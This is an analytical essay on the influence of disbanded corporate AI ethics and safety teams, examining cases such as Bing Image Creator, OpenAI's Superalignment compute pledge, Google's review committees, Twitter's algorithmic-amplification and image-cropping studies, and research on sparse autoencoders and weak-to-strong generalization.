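Microsoft and its ethics staff have both given accounts of their dispute over Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. Platformer reports that in tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, was enough to produce the near-copies that the Ethics and Society team warned about in its 2022 memo.

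The staff also worried about ownership and consent. OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made, and the staff thought it "ethically suspect" to treat someone as the owner of a picture that replicated another person's work. They also thought few artists had agreed to have their work used as training data.

They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work for sale when someone searched for the artist's name. Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before the launch and that the memo led to further work by its responsible AI team.

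Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have turned down the two proposals and changed something else. Platformer's article does not describe the modification, so we can't judge how much it helped. The marketplace would have been a new business with its own costs, and a company could reasonably decline to build one. Blocking names was a much smaller request, so refusing it is better evidence that the product team put the launch first.

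Microsoft's reply counts against the view that the team had little influence. If the company did change the tool because of the memo, the team influenced a product in the same autumn that Microsoft cut it to about seven people. The employees' account supports the sceptics better, even though the employees were defending the team. Each side had a motive for its account, since Microsoft wanted to look responsive and the employees wanted to show that executives had ignored a sound warning.

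The memo's language fits the pattern that Ahlawat and colleagues describe. The staff may have cared more about the artists than about Microsoft's publicity, but they stressed the risk to the brand, which executives had reason to take seriously.

### Superalignment's computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team needed compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the company's leadership decided how much the team received. The team did not need a product manager's consent.

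OpenAI made its pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. It announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The compute was to be used over four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which was the team's own subject. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

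*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said it got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

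Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, later reported that the team's share of compute was around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

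The sources disagree about when the compute shortage began. Five told Kahn it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the quarrel with Sutskever cannot fully explain it, and it becomes more likely that OpenAI had no firm plan to deliver the compute.

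Five US senators asked Altman about the pledge in a letter, and OpenAI answered that summer. *Letter to OpenAI*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. The company replied that it would keep its promise, NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports. It said the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to one team. Its answer on this point did not say how much compute it had allocated so far.

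The 2023 announcement gives OpenAI some support, because it mentioned many teams. Others had understood the pledge differently. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib described it as a promise to the team itself. The reply to the senators also widened the pledge's purpose from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety", which could include ordinary work on the safety of ChatGPT. The original announcement had said that the new team's work was in addition to such work, so it would be a stretch to count the ordinary work towards the 20 per cent.

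The timetable was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, which would run until July 2027, the share that Tech Brew reports would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so any computing power delivered later could only have helped whoever took over the work.

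The shortage makes it hard to judge the team by its results. It published some research, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Even a group with excellent ideas could have little to show after ten months with so few chips. The refusals do not prove that the blocked experiments would have worked. OpenAI's leaders may have thought other projects more promising. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

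Salib rejects the possibility that the team's work had become obsolete. Sutskever and Leike were leading AI researchers who could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, possibly without leaving the company, so they did not need to defend a useless team to keep their careers. This is good evidence that they believed in the research, but weaker evidence that they were right, since talented people can be sincere about a project that fails.

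### Whether the rejected advice was good

The interview studies show that most ethics staff had no power to make decisions, but they offer much less evidence on whether product teams would have done better to listen to them. Some of the best evidence comes from crises. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that they got far more control than usual when a problem was already damaging a company's reputation, or during elections and public unrest. One said the staff could then be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Another developed an emergency measure for sensitive content that grew into a broader project.

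Executives would probably not have turned to these people in an emergency if they thought the advice was useless. This suggests that a lack of authority, more than a lack of good ideas, held the staff back at other times. However, a crisis makes a harm obvious, so the advice may have been easier to believe then. Some executives may only have wanted to be seen doing something.

Two other findings favour the ethics staff. Interviewees who worked on generative AI said that some of the problems that dominated the news after a release had been known beforehand, but that nobody had made fixing them a priority. A trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave often met product teams who feared that ethics work would make their models less accurate, but in his experience it did not.

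Ethics staff did not always think they should have made the final decision. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that it was frustrating to see product teams compromise on ethics to move faster, but that product managers were still the right people to decide because they also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. Others thought companies sometimes needed to release an experimental product to learn how people used it, and that too much caution would prevent this. Product teams said they knew their own systems best, but when they dealt with ethical problems on their own, they sometimes did it so badly that ethics staff had to repair or replace the work.

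Nearly all these judgements come from people assessing their own advice, and they are more likely to remember the warnings that came true. Assessing the advice properly would require a list of every warning a team gave, including those that product teams ignored without harm, and neither study includes one. A company might be able to compile such a list from its internal reviews, but its lawyers would have good reason to object, because it would show which dangers the company knew about at launch.

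## Launches that were blocked, limited or changed

Most of the ethics staff in those interviews could only advise. Some large companies also had review bodies that could refuse a product or a deal, and a few of their refusals are public. Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM and described several refusals in a September 2021 report, which Claims Journal republished.

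### Credit scores

In September 2020, Google's cloud-computing unit considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to. The unit thought annual sales of AI credit scoring might reach billions of dollars, and it wanted a share. The deal first needed approval from an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside Google as Lemonaid. The committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company.

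Lemonaid voted unanimously against the deal that October. Its members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and might therefore repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They also decided to refuse all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve such concerns. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee, and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a general ruling.

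The committee seems to have had considerable influence, since it turned down money that Google Cloud wanted and then ruled out a whole line of business. However, it told the sales team that the unit still aimed to develop credit applications once research on bias had advanced enough. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) lists finance among the focus areas of the company's reviews of generative AI projects. Some financial projects had probably reached the reviewers by then, though finance covers much more than credit scoring.

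### Emotions, voices and masks

Google's most senior ethics panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, had more than a dozen members, all top executives and engineers. In 2020 it held back new services that infer people's emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial expression with different feelings. A second committee at Google Cloud, known as Iced Tea, blocked 13 planned labels, including embarrassment and contentment, for a tool that sorted photographs of faces by emotion.

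Google had released the tool's four existing labels (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) in 2015. Iced Tea put those under review as well and was considering a replacement that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

Google launched the four original labels three years before it set up its ethics committees, and the committees blocked the next 13. This is the closest thing in the Reuters report to a before-and-after test of a review body's effect. The comparison is imperfect because public criticism of AI also grew in those years and might have made Google more cautious without any committee. But the companies acknowledged to Reuters that they used to launch AI services with few ethical safeguards and deal with misuse or bias in later updates. Criticism alone might therefore have led Google to withdraw the 13 labels only after complaints, whereas the committees stopped them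 before anyone had used them.

Microsoft had software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. Its Sensitive Uses panel, made up of specialists in fields such as human rights and engineering, debated the software for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. The software could restore speech to people with impairments, but people could also use it to fake a politician's statements. The panel eventually approved it, and Microsoft fully released it as Custom Neural Voice in February 2021. Customers had to show that the person whose voice they copied had consented, and a team that included staff trained in Microsoft's AI policy had to approve each purchase.

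These rules changed the product customers could buy, so they count as influence. But some people who had lost their speech may have waited two years longer for the technology because of them.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board, made up of about 20 department heads, declined the request. It concluded that manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. Within months, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service, so the refusal probably prevented only a short-lived project.

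### More than 500 reviews

None of these bodies was one of the disbanded teams, though Google's Responsible Innovation team ran the company-wide reviews of AI projects. Google reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, and said most of them concerned the use of generative AI models in products.

That total includes every review, regardless of outcome. Google has mostly described the results in words rather than numbers. In 2018, after the first 100 or so reviews, the Google executive Kent Walker wrote that most cases had "aligned with the principles", according to WinBuzzer. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI* reports that some reviews led Google to modify its research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading. Google also held off on offering outside developers a general-purpose face-recognition tool,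 according to Business Insider.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* gives a similar account of ProFair, a group in the same central team that tested products for unfair bias. Most ProFair reviews ended in approval, on condition that the product team applied the reviewers' suggestions. For datasets and models, the product team usually had to publish a document explaining where the data came from or how well the model did in fairness tests. The number of reviews with this requirement rose by 68 per cent in a year, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Such documents are useful, but a product team can write one without changing the product.

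Google's totals are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 post refers to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. If the number more than doubled to just over 500 in 2023, there were only about 250 in 2022. Both statements could be true if Google did far more reviews in the earlier years, or if it counted brief consultations in only one of the totals. In either case, dividing the known refusals by the known reviews would not give a meaningful rate.

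The sources differ even on the possible results of a review. The post lists approval, approval with conditions, and non-approval, while the longer 2022 report lists approval, approval with recommendations, and "more holistic rework". A team told to rework its whole product may see little difference between that and a refusal, but reviewers have less power if they can only ask for rework.

### Pictures of people

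The 2022 report describes one case from start to finish, involving Imagen and Parti, two Google systems that make pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that people could use them to produce deepfakes (convincing fake images of real people), pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. Google blocked the systems from depicting people, even in internal tests. Google's account does not identify who made the decision.

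Testers were disappointed that the systems did not show people, especially because other organisations' models could. Google's researchers looked for a safe way to relax the rule. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the ones that looked like photographs. The software worked well enough that Google began to allow people in the images as long as no face was photorealistic. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

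By the end of 2023, Google had also discussed generating photorealistic images of people. It weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses that needed good pictures, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

The limit was real, and Google loosened it twice. Competition evidently played a part, since testers pointed to what rival systems could do. The first relaxation also followed an experiment that gave Google some reason to think a narrower rule would work. The researchers would have had less reason to run that experiment without the original block.

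LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation, went through eleven reviews, and Google let outsiders try it in a restricted online test space. In 2023, Google tested its chatbot Bard for situations in which users might mistake it for a person, then limited how far Bard could refer to itself in human terms. Google attributes this change to testing and does not tie it to Bard's ethics review, so it is weaker evidence of the reviewers' influence than the Imagen case.

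### The race filter in Facebook Dating

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had no comparable veto. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compared the team she had helped found to a family doctor, who tries to prevent illness and refers patients to specialists. Other teams responsible for matters such as privacy and safety reviewed products before launch. Zvika Krieger, who led Responsible Innovation, wanted to meet product teams early enough to ask whether they should build the product at all. In Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (2021), he called an ethics check a week before launch "not a real engagement".

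The best-known result of Meta's Responsible Innovation team concerns Facebook's dating service, which does not let users filter potential matches by race. Krieger gave the example to the Wall Street Journal when Meta closed the team in 2022, and other outlets described the team's role differently. Sinclair's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reports that Krieger said the team was "involved in" the decision. PC Gamer writes that the team "advised" the dating service against a filter, while Information Age's *Meta closes Responsible Innovation team after one year* attributes the choice to the team.

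Krieger's wording, as Sinclair reports it, is the safest. He had every reason to claim more for a team that had just closed, so his modest claim is easier to believe. It leaves open whether the dating service's managers had already decided against the filter. ADN America's *Facebook parent Meta closes team that monitors downsides to its products* (2022) adds that other dating apps soon did the same, but names none. If they did, they may have been following Facebook, or the whole industry may have been responding to the same public mood.

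Responsible Innovation also worked on a label that let businesses on Instagram identify themselves as Black-owned. The product team worried that the label would attract harassment, so it consulted Responsible Innovation, did research with Black business owners and spoke to outside experts, then took steps to limit abuse (Stewart, 2021, *Problems versus dilemmas*). Because the advice came from three sources, nobody can say how much of the final design came from Responsible Innovation.

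Krieger said in 2021 that considering harm early often saved product teams time. Information Age reports that his team consulted with more than 100 product teams. That is a wide reach for about two dozen people, but it doesn't show how many product teams took the advice.

Krieger also told the Journal that the team had particular support from Meta's chief technology officer, Michael Schroepfer, who announced his departure a year before the closure. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar problem when it lost Ilya Sutskever. An adviser can lose influence when one executive leaves, but a committee with written power to refuse a deal at least keeps that power after the people who granted it have left.

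### Who should get the credit

The table below separates the people who decided from the disbanded teams.

| Decision | Who decided | Known part of a disbanded team | Other pressure in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's refusal of a credit-scoring deal | Lemonaid committee | None reported | Laws against discrimination in lending |
| Google's block on 13 emotion labels | Executive council, then Iced Tea committee | Responsible Innovation ran the review process, and its head explained the decisions to Reuters | Public criticism of AI that reads faces |
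| Microsoft's rules for copied voices | Sensitive Uses panel | None reported | Fear of political deepfakes |
| IBM's refusal of fever and mask detection | Ethics board | None | Privacy concerns; IBM's later exit from face recognition |
| Google's limits on pictures of people | Not stated | Central team's reviewers raised the risks | Risk of scandal, though rivals pulled the other way |
| No race filter in Facebook Dating | Not stated | Responsible Innovation was involved | Likely accusations of racism |

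Half of these decisions have no reported connection with any disbanded team. The Reuters report on Microsoft does not mention the company's Ethics and Society team. The decisions show that ethics specialists could stop or limit a product when a company gave them a vote, but they are much weaker evidence about what specialists could do without a vote.

Still, a review body can only judge what somebody brings to it. At Google, the Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and initial assessments, according to WinBuzzer. Google's *AI Principles review process* compares the work to case law: reviewers looked up earlier decisions, consulted experts on matters such as privacy and fairness, and passed a case to senior executives if it might affect several products. Those executives had other jobs to do, so someone else probably did the research on how facial expressions vary across cultures.

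If executives would have blocked a harmful feature six times out of ten on their own, and nine times out of ten with a good analysis, the analysts deserve credit for three tenths of the value of a block, although they cast no vote. They deserve no credit if the executives would have blocked the feature anyway, and nearly all of it if nobody else would have noticed the feature. To find out which case was typical, someone would need to read the committees' internal papers and ask the members what had changed their minds.

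Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published a year after the company split the Responsible Innovation team, describes executive reviewers who assess test results and risks before they decide on a launch. Google therefore still had people who could block a launch. Whether they received equally good advice depends partly on where the old team's reviewers went.

Legal and reputational pressure is harder to separate from the work of ethics staff than it appears in the table. Companies set up the committees as political and public scrutiny of AI grew, so the pressure affected launches partly through them. Someone also has to recognise which products will cause trouble. A lawyer might have stopped the credit-scoring deal because many countries already banned discrimination in lending, but would mainly have asked whether Google itself was liable, and the client would have made the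 loans. The European Union's AI Act, which requires checks on credit-scoring systems, was still a draft when Reuters published its report, nearly a year after Lemonaid's vote.

Concern for reputation alone would most likely have been enough in the case of the race filter, because anyone at Facebook could have foreseen the bad press. It was least likely to be enough for the emotion labels, because a label for contentment does not look dangerous until someone explains how badly it might work across cultures.

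### Why so few refusals are known

Companies rarely announce turning a client away, and Reuters did not name the financial firm or IBM's client. Almost all accounts of known refusals come from the companies themselves. By September 2021, Google had faced months of criticism over the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, so it had a reason to talk about ethics committees that worked. The published cases probably make the companies look better than a random sample would.

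The known cases are probably only a small part of the total, since a company has little to gain from publicising dull or embarrassing refusals. Staff occasionally disclose them. Twitter staff published the research behind a change to its image cropping, and Microsoft staff told a journalist about the Bing Image Creator memo. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that ethics committees would be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but that he did not think this was realistic. He preferred outside oversight, which would also leave records that companies do not control.

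Even a complete list of refusals would not show how much harm they prevented. Nobody can identify the borrowers whom Google's credit-scoring system would have scored unfairly, because Google never built it. The client may also have bought a similar system elsewhere, in which case the refusal did not reduce the harm. US congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for the good of society worry about their competitors. He thought new laws would put them all on an equal footing.

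Some refusals may have done harm. Google hoped AI would one day help more people get financial services, and a well-designed system might have approved borrowers whom banks overlook. The 2022 report instructs Google's reviewers to count the harm of not launching a product as well as the harm of launching it, and gives medical diagnosis as an example.

When one company holds back a product and another releases something similar, the harm caused by the released product is a rough guide to what the first company avoided. For example, a researcher could study how people misused other organisations' image generators during the period when those could depict people and Google's could not. The comparison would be imperfect, since Google has far more users than most of its rivals and might have built better filters.

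Comparison with rival products works less well for the early advice that Krieger wanted to give, because an idea dropped at a first meeting may have no rival equivalent. This kind of team leaves less evidence the better it does its job, but a team that everyone ignores leaves just as little, so a lack of evidence doesn't show which kind of team it was.

### How long a restriction lasts

The value of a refusal also depends on how long the company keeps to it. Lemonaid's ban on credit deals was to last until research improved, Google relaxed its rule on pictures of people within about two years, and IBM left the business in which it had refused a client. The 2021 accounts of these refusals are therefore a poor guide to what the companies refuse in 2026.

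Someone also has to decide when the condition for lifting a temporary ban has been met. In the credit-scoring case, that person would have to follow the research on bias and judge whether it was good enough to use on real borrowers, while colleagues in sales waited for permission to enter a market worth billions.

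## Their research, and who else could have done it

Research papers have dates and named authors, so the sceptics' second premise, duplication, is easier to test than the first.

Three questions help test whether the work could have been replaced. Did it need *internal access*, meaning use of a company's private data, models, experiments or launch plans? Did outsiders produce the same result at about the same time? Did anyone use the result in a product or in further research?

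The work was probably replaceable if someone else published the same result within a few months. If nobody did, outsiders may have lacked access, or they may have dropped the problem once a company published an answer. In the second case, the work was replaceable even though no duplicate exists. Even a unique result may not have been much of a loss if nobody used it.

The test works for Twitter's META team and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which published their findings, but it is of little use for the advisory teams at Microsoft and Meta, whose work rarely led to papers.

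### Politics on Twitter's timeline

In 2016 Twitter began ranking the posts on its home page by how likely each user was to like, share or reply to them. It kept a random 1 per cent of accounts on the old feed, which showed the latest posts first, as a baseline for improving the ranking. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues used this control group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to find out whether the ranking favoured some politicians over others.

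The control group contained 11,617,373 accounts, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Nearly 2 million of them were active each day. The researchers compared them with a random 4 per cent of accounts that had the ranked feed, and followed posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. Leaving out a small correction for days with very few viewers, their measure was:

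amplification = (ranked users reached ÷ (4 × chronological users reached) − 1) × 100%

The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large as the chronological group. If 8,000 ranked users and 1,000 chronological users saw a party's posts on a given day, amplification was 100 per cent, meaning ranking doubled the party's audience.

The researchers compared the largest mainstream left-wing party in each country with its right-wing rival. The gap was widest in Canada and the United Kingdom.

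| Country | Left | Right | Which side ranking favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals (43%) | Conservatives (167%) | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour (112%) | Conservatives (176%) | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democratic Party | Liberal Democratic Party | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialist Workers' Party | People's Party | Right |
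| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies | No significant difference |

Ranking amplified Canada's Conservatives even though they were in opposition, so it did not simply boost governing parties. It also generally amplified moderate parties more than far-left and far-right ones, contrary to what many people believed.

When the researchers looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Results for individuals and parties can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose that two politicians from one party each reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and that ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. The party's reach doubles if both politicians are shown to the same 200 people, but quadruples if they are shown to two separate groups of 200, even though each politician's audience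 is the same size in both cases.

The study could not explain why the right did better. When Twitter announced the results in October 2021, it said that finding the cause would take further analysis and that this was part of META's mission. META's leaders discussed possible causes in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. The ranking software might be responsible, or right-wing politicians might write posts that attract more comments, and the software then ranks those posts higher. Twitter would have needed to know the cause before deciding whether to change anything.

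META's leaders presented the study to the press, but Huszár and colleagues conceived it in November 2019 and sent the manuscript to a journal editor in September 2020, before Twitter formed META. A research group called Cortex Applied Research gave them staff time for it. At least one author, Luca Belli, later worked in META, while another, Moritz Hardt, was a Berkeley academic whom Twitter paid as a consultant. This case partly supports the sceptics, because people outside the ethics team did the main work, but they could do it only because Twitter gave them the data.

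Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because Twitter never released data from users' ranked timelines. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2026), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues worked around this by creating 20 automated accounts before the US elections of November 2022. Each account began by following one Senate candidate and then added others. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, leaving 18 to analyse. The ranked feed moved the content shown to the accounts slightly to the right, but the choice of whom to follow had a larger effect.

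Duskin and colleagues say this corroborates the Twitter study. It is useful confirmation, but it came from 18 accounts in one country, more than two years after the period Twitter's researchers examined. Canadians could not have learned from it how much more Twitter amplified one of their parties than another.

Other outsiders recruited volunteers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8 per cent for 51 far-left participants who followed them. Because the group was so small, the margin of error ran from 5.0 to 42.6 per cent. Another team asked users about the posts in their feeds and found that ranking favoured partisan posts and posts hostile to the other side, and made users feel worse about their political opponents (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).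 An earlier version of that study also found that Elon Musk's account received far more amplification than any other.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a ranking algorithm, including things that Twitter's own study did not cover, but they have much more trouble measuring who sees what across a whole country. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* examined how people responded to posts by members of the US Congress. Its data did not include the number of views, so it could not fully separate how often people saw a post from how readily they reacted to it.

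Academics have used the Twitter study widely, but Twitter did not announce any change to its ranking as a result. The unfinished search for a cause therefore shows what was lost in the closure better than the paper does. According to ForkLog, Chowdhury said that META had paused work before Musk took over, and a former manager, Joan Deitchman, said the team had been studying algorithmic amplification, among other subjects. Twitter had said that META was arranging for outside researchers to reproduce such studies without exposing users' private data. If that arrangement had lasted, outsiders could have replaced much more of the team's work.

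### Faces in Twitter's image previews

Twitter users discovered the problem behind META's best-known result. From 2018, Twitter's software cropped large photographs to fit the timeline, around the point it predicted people would look at first. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it seemed to choose white faces over Black ones. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter replied that its tests had not shown racial or gender bias.

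Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the software again in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to META, and Mishra to another research team at Twitter. They took celebrity photographs from a public database, joined two at random, and recorded which person the software chose. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. Software with no preference would have chosen each group about half the time.

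Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the cropping software chose women over men 58 per cent of the time and white people over Black people 54 per cent of the time. The software chose white women over Black women 57 per cent of the time, and white men over Black men 52 per cent. The largest gap Yee and colleagues found was between white women and Black men, where the software chose the woman in 63.5 per cent of pairs.

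Earlier tests missed this because they used too few pairs. With 10,000 pairs, chance can shift a result by about 1 percentage point either way. Twitter's previous test used 200 pairs for each comparison, which gives a margin of about 7 points, too wide to detect a 4-point preference reliably. One user ran a careful test with 92 pairs, a margin of about 10 points, and found a preference for Black faces. Yee and colleagues thought this might be because the user's photographs had white backgrounds, against which dark skin stands out.

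The researchers found some support for this explanation. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. The software may therefore have responded more to contrast than to race itself, though they stressed that this would not excuse the result. They did not confirm another complaint, that the software cropped photographs to women's bodies. About three crops in 100 missed the head, for men and women alike, and most of those centred on something like the number on a sports shirt.

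Internal access made this work much easier but was not strictly necessary. The photographs were public, and anyone could post an image of two faces and see which one Twitter showed. But an outsider would have had to do this thousands of times and would not have seen the scores that helped the researchers look for a cause.

Twitter began showing ordinary photographs in full to some users of its phone apps in March 2021, and to all of them by May. It said that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture. Yee and colleagues had recommended dropping the automatic crop even if it could be made perfectly even-handed, because it took that choice away from users. The study deserves some of the credit, but Twitter had promised changes in its first reply to the complaints, months before the study came out.

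META then made it easier for outsiders to do its work. It released its code and, through Chowdhury's public contest, paid people to find more faults. Platformer reports that the winning entry showed the software favored young, slim, light-skinned faces. Other entrants found bias against people with white or grey hair and in favor of English over Arabic writing. Outsiders found all of this within a few months, but only after someone inside Twitter had persuaded the company to let them examine the software.

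### Readable features inside a language model

OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders has the closest substitutes of all the disbanded teams' research. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly because each number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe each list with a few items from a very large set. Researchers call these items latents or features, and hope each will correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or an emotion.

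Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version with two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the model's list of numbers. The first step scores every latent, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which produces z. The second step uses the remaining latents to approximate x, and the result is x̂. Training adjusts the weights (W_enc and W_dec) and the constant b_pre to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Earlier versions instead used a penalty that limited the number of active latents but also weakened the useful ones.

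"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" came out in June 2024, the month after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. A footnote credits the work to the team's interpretability group, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike are among the authors. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the internal activations of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Nobody outside the company could have done this, because only OpenAI had access to those activations.

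Researchers outside OpenAI had already used the method. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who did not work for a large AI company, showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in small language models that anyone can download. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published similar results on a small model that October. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Adly Templeton and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. OpenAI's paper appeared about two weeks later.

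OpenAI's researchers did make a technical advance, by reducing the proportion of "dead" latents, which never respond to anything. Large autoencoders tend to have many of them. Gao and colleagues report that Anthropic's autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own, 7 per cent were dead, leaving roughly 15 million alive from a much smaller total. They also proposed new ways to measure the quality of the features, and released their code with a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, a small public model.

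Even so, their autoencoder lost a lot of information. When they replaced some of GPT-4's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model's predictions worsened to about the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

If OpenAI had never formed Superalignment, other researchers would probably have built large sparse autoencoders at about the same time, and perhaps found better ways to train them some months later. Research is seldom duplicated more closely than that. But the substitute for the work on a leading model came from another company with its own leading model, so the argument would fail if every such company closed its interpretability team.

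Interest in sparse autoencoders has since become more mixed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler techniques had done better at detecting harmful requests, and gave the method a lower priority. If the method turns out to matter less than people hoped in 2024, interrupting this work was a small loss, regardless of who else was doing it.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

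Superalignment's other major paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had no close match when it came out in December 2023. Nobody could directly test ways of supervising AI more capable than people, because no such system existed. In the paper, Burns and colleagues proposed a stand-in for the problem, in which a small model supervises a large one.

The experiment has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out clearly. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers, to serve as the weak supervisor. Next, they train a large model on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

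PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 per cent, and the large model trained on correct answers 90 per cent. The student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. The share rose to nearly 80 per cent when they changed the training to make the student more confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the supervisor. The method worked much less well when they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, which was discouraging because companies use such predictions to train chatbots.

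At the time, outsiders could not retrain GPT-4 in this way, but they could run the same experiment on smaller models. OpenAI released code for it and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on related problems. In January 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues published a study, evidently begun independently, showing that models trained on easy questions could do surprisingly well on hard ones. Their question was similar enough to OpenAI's to suggest that someone else would soon have tried OpenAI's experiment, though perhaps not on a model as capable as GPT-4.

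Outsiders took up the work quickly. By February 2024, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) had reported that, on OpenAI's image recognition test, the student recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the large model could be, but steadily less of it as the supervisor got worse. This limitation matters because people might one day be much weaker than the systems they supervise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later used mathematical analysis to argue that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the way the student is trained. It also warned that too much training on the supervisor's answers makes the student copy the supervisor's errors.

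The team therefore seems to have been harder to replace when it was posing the problem than once others began to solve it. Research on the question continued after OpenAI dissolved the team, some of it by former members. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the paper, has since worked on automated safety research at Anthropic. Closing a team before it has posed its next question may do more harm than closing it afterwards, but nobody can measure the difference without knowing what the team would have asked.

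AI systems have also begun to do this kind of research. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working on weak-to-strong training had outperformed human researchers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap and the human researchers 23 per cent.

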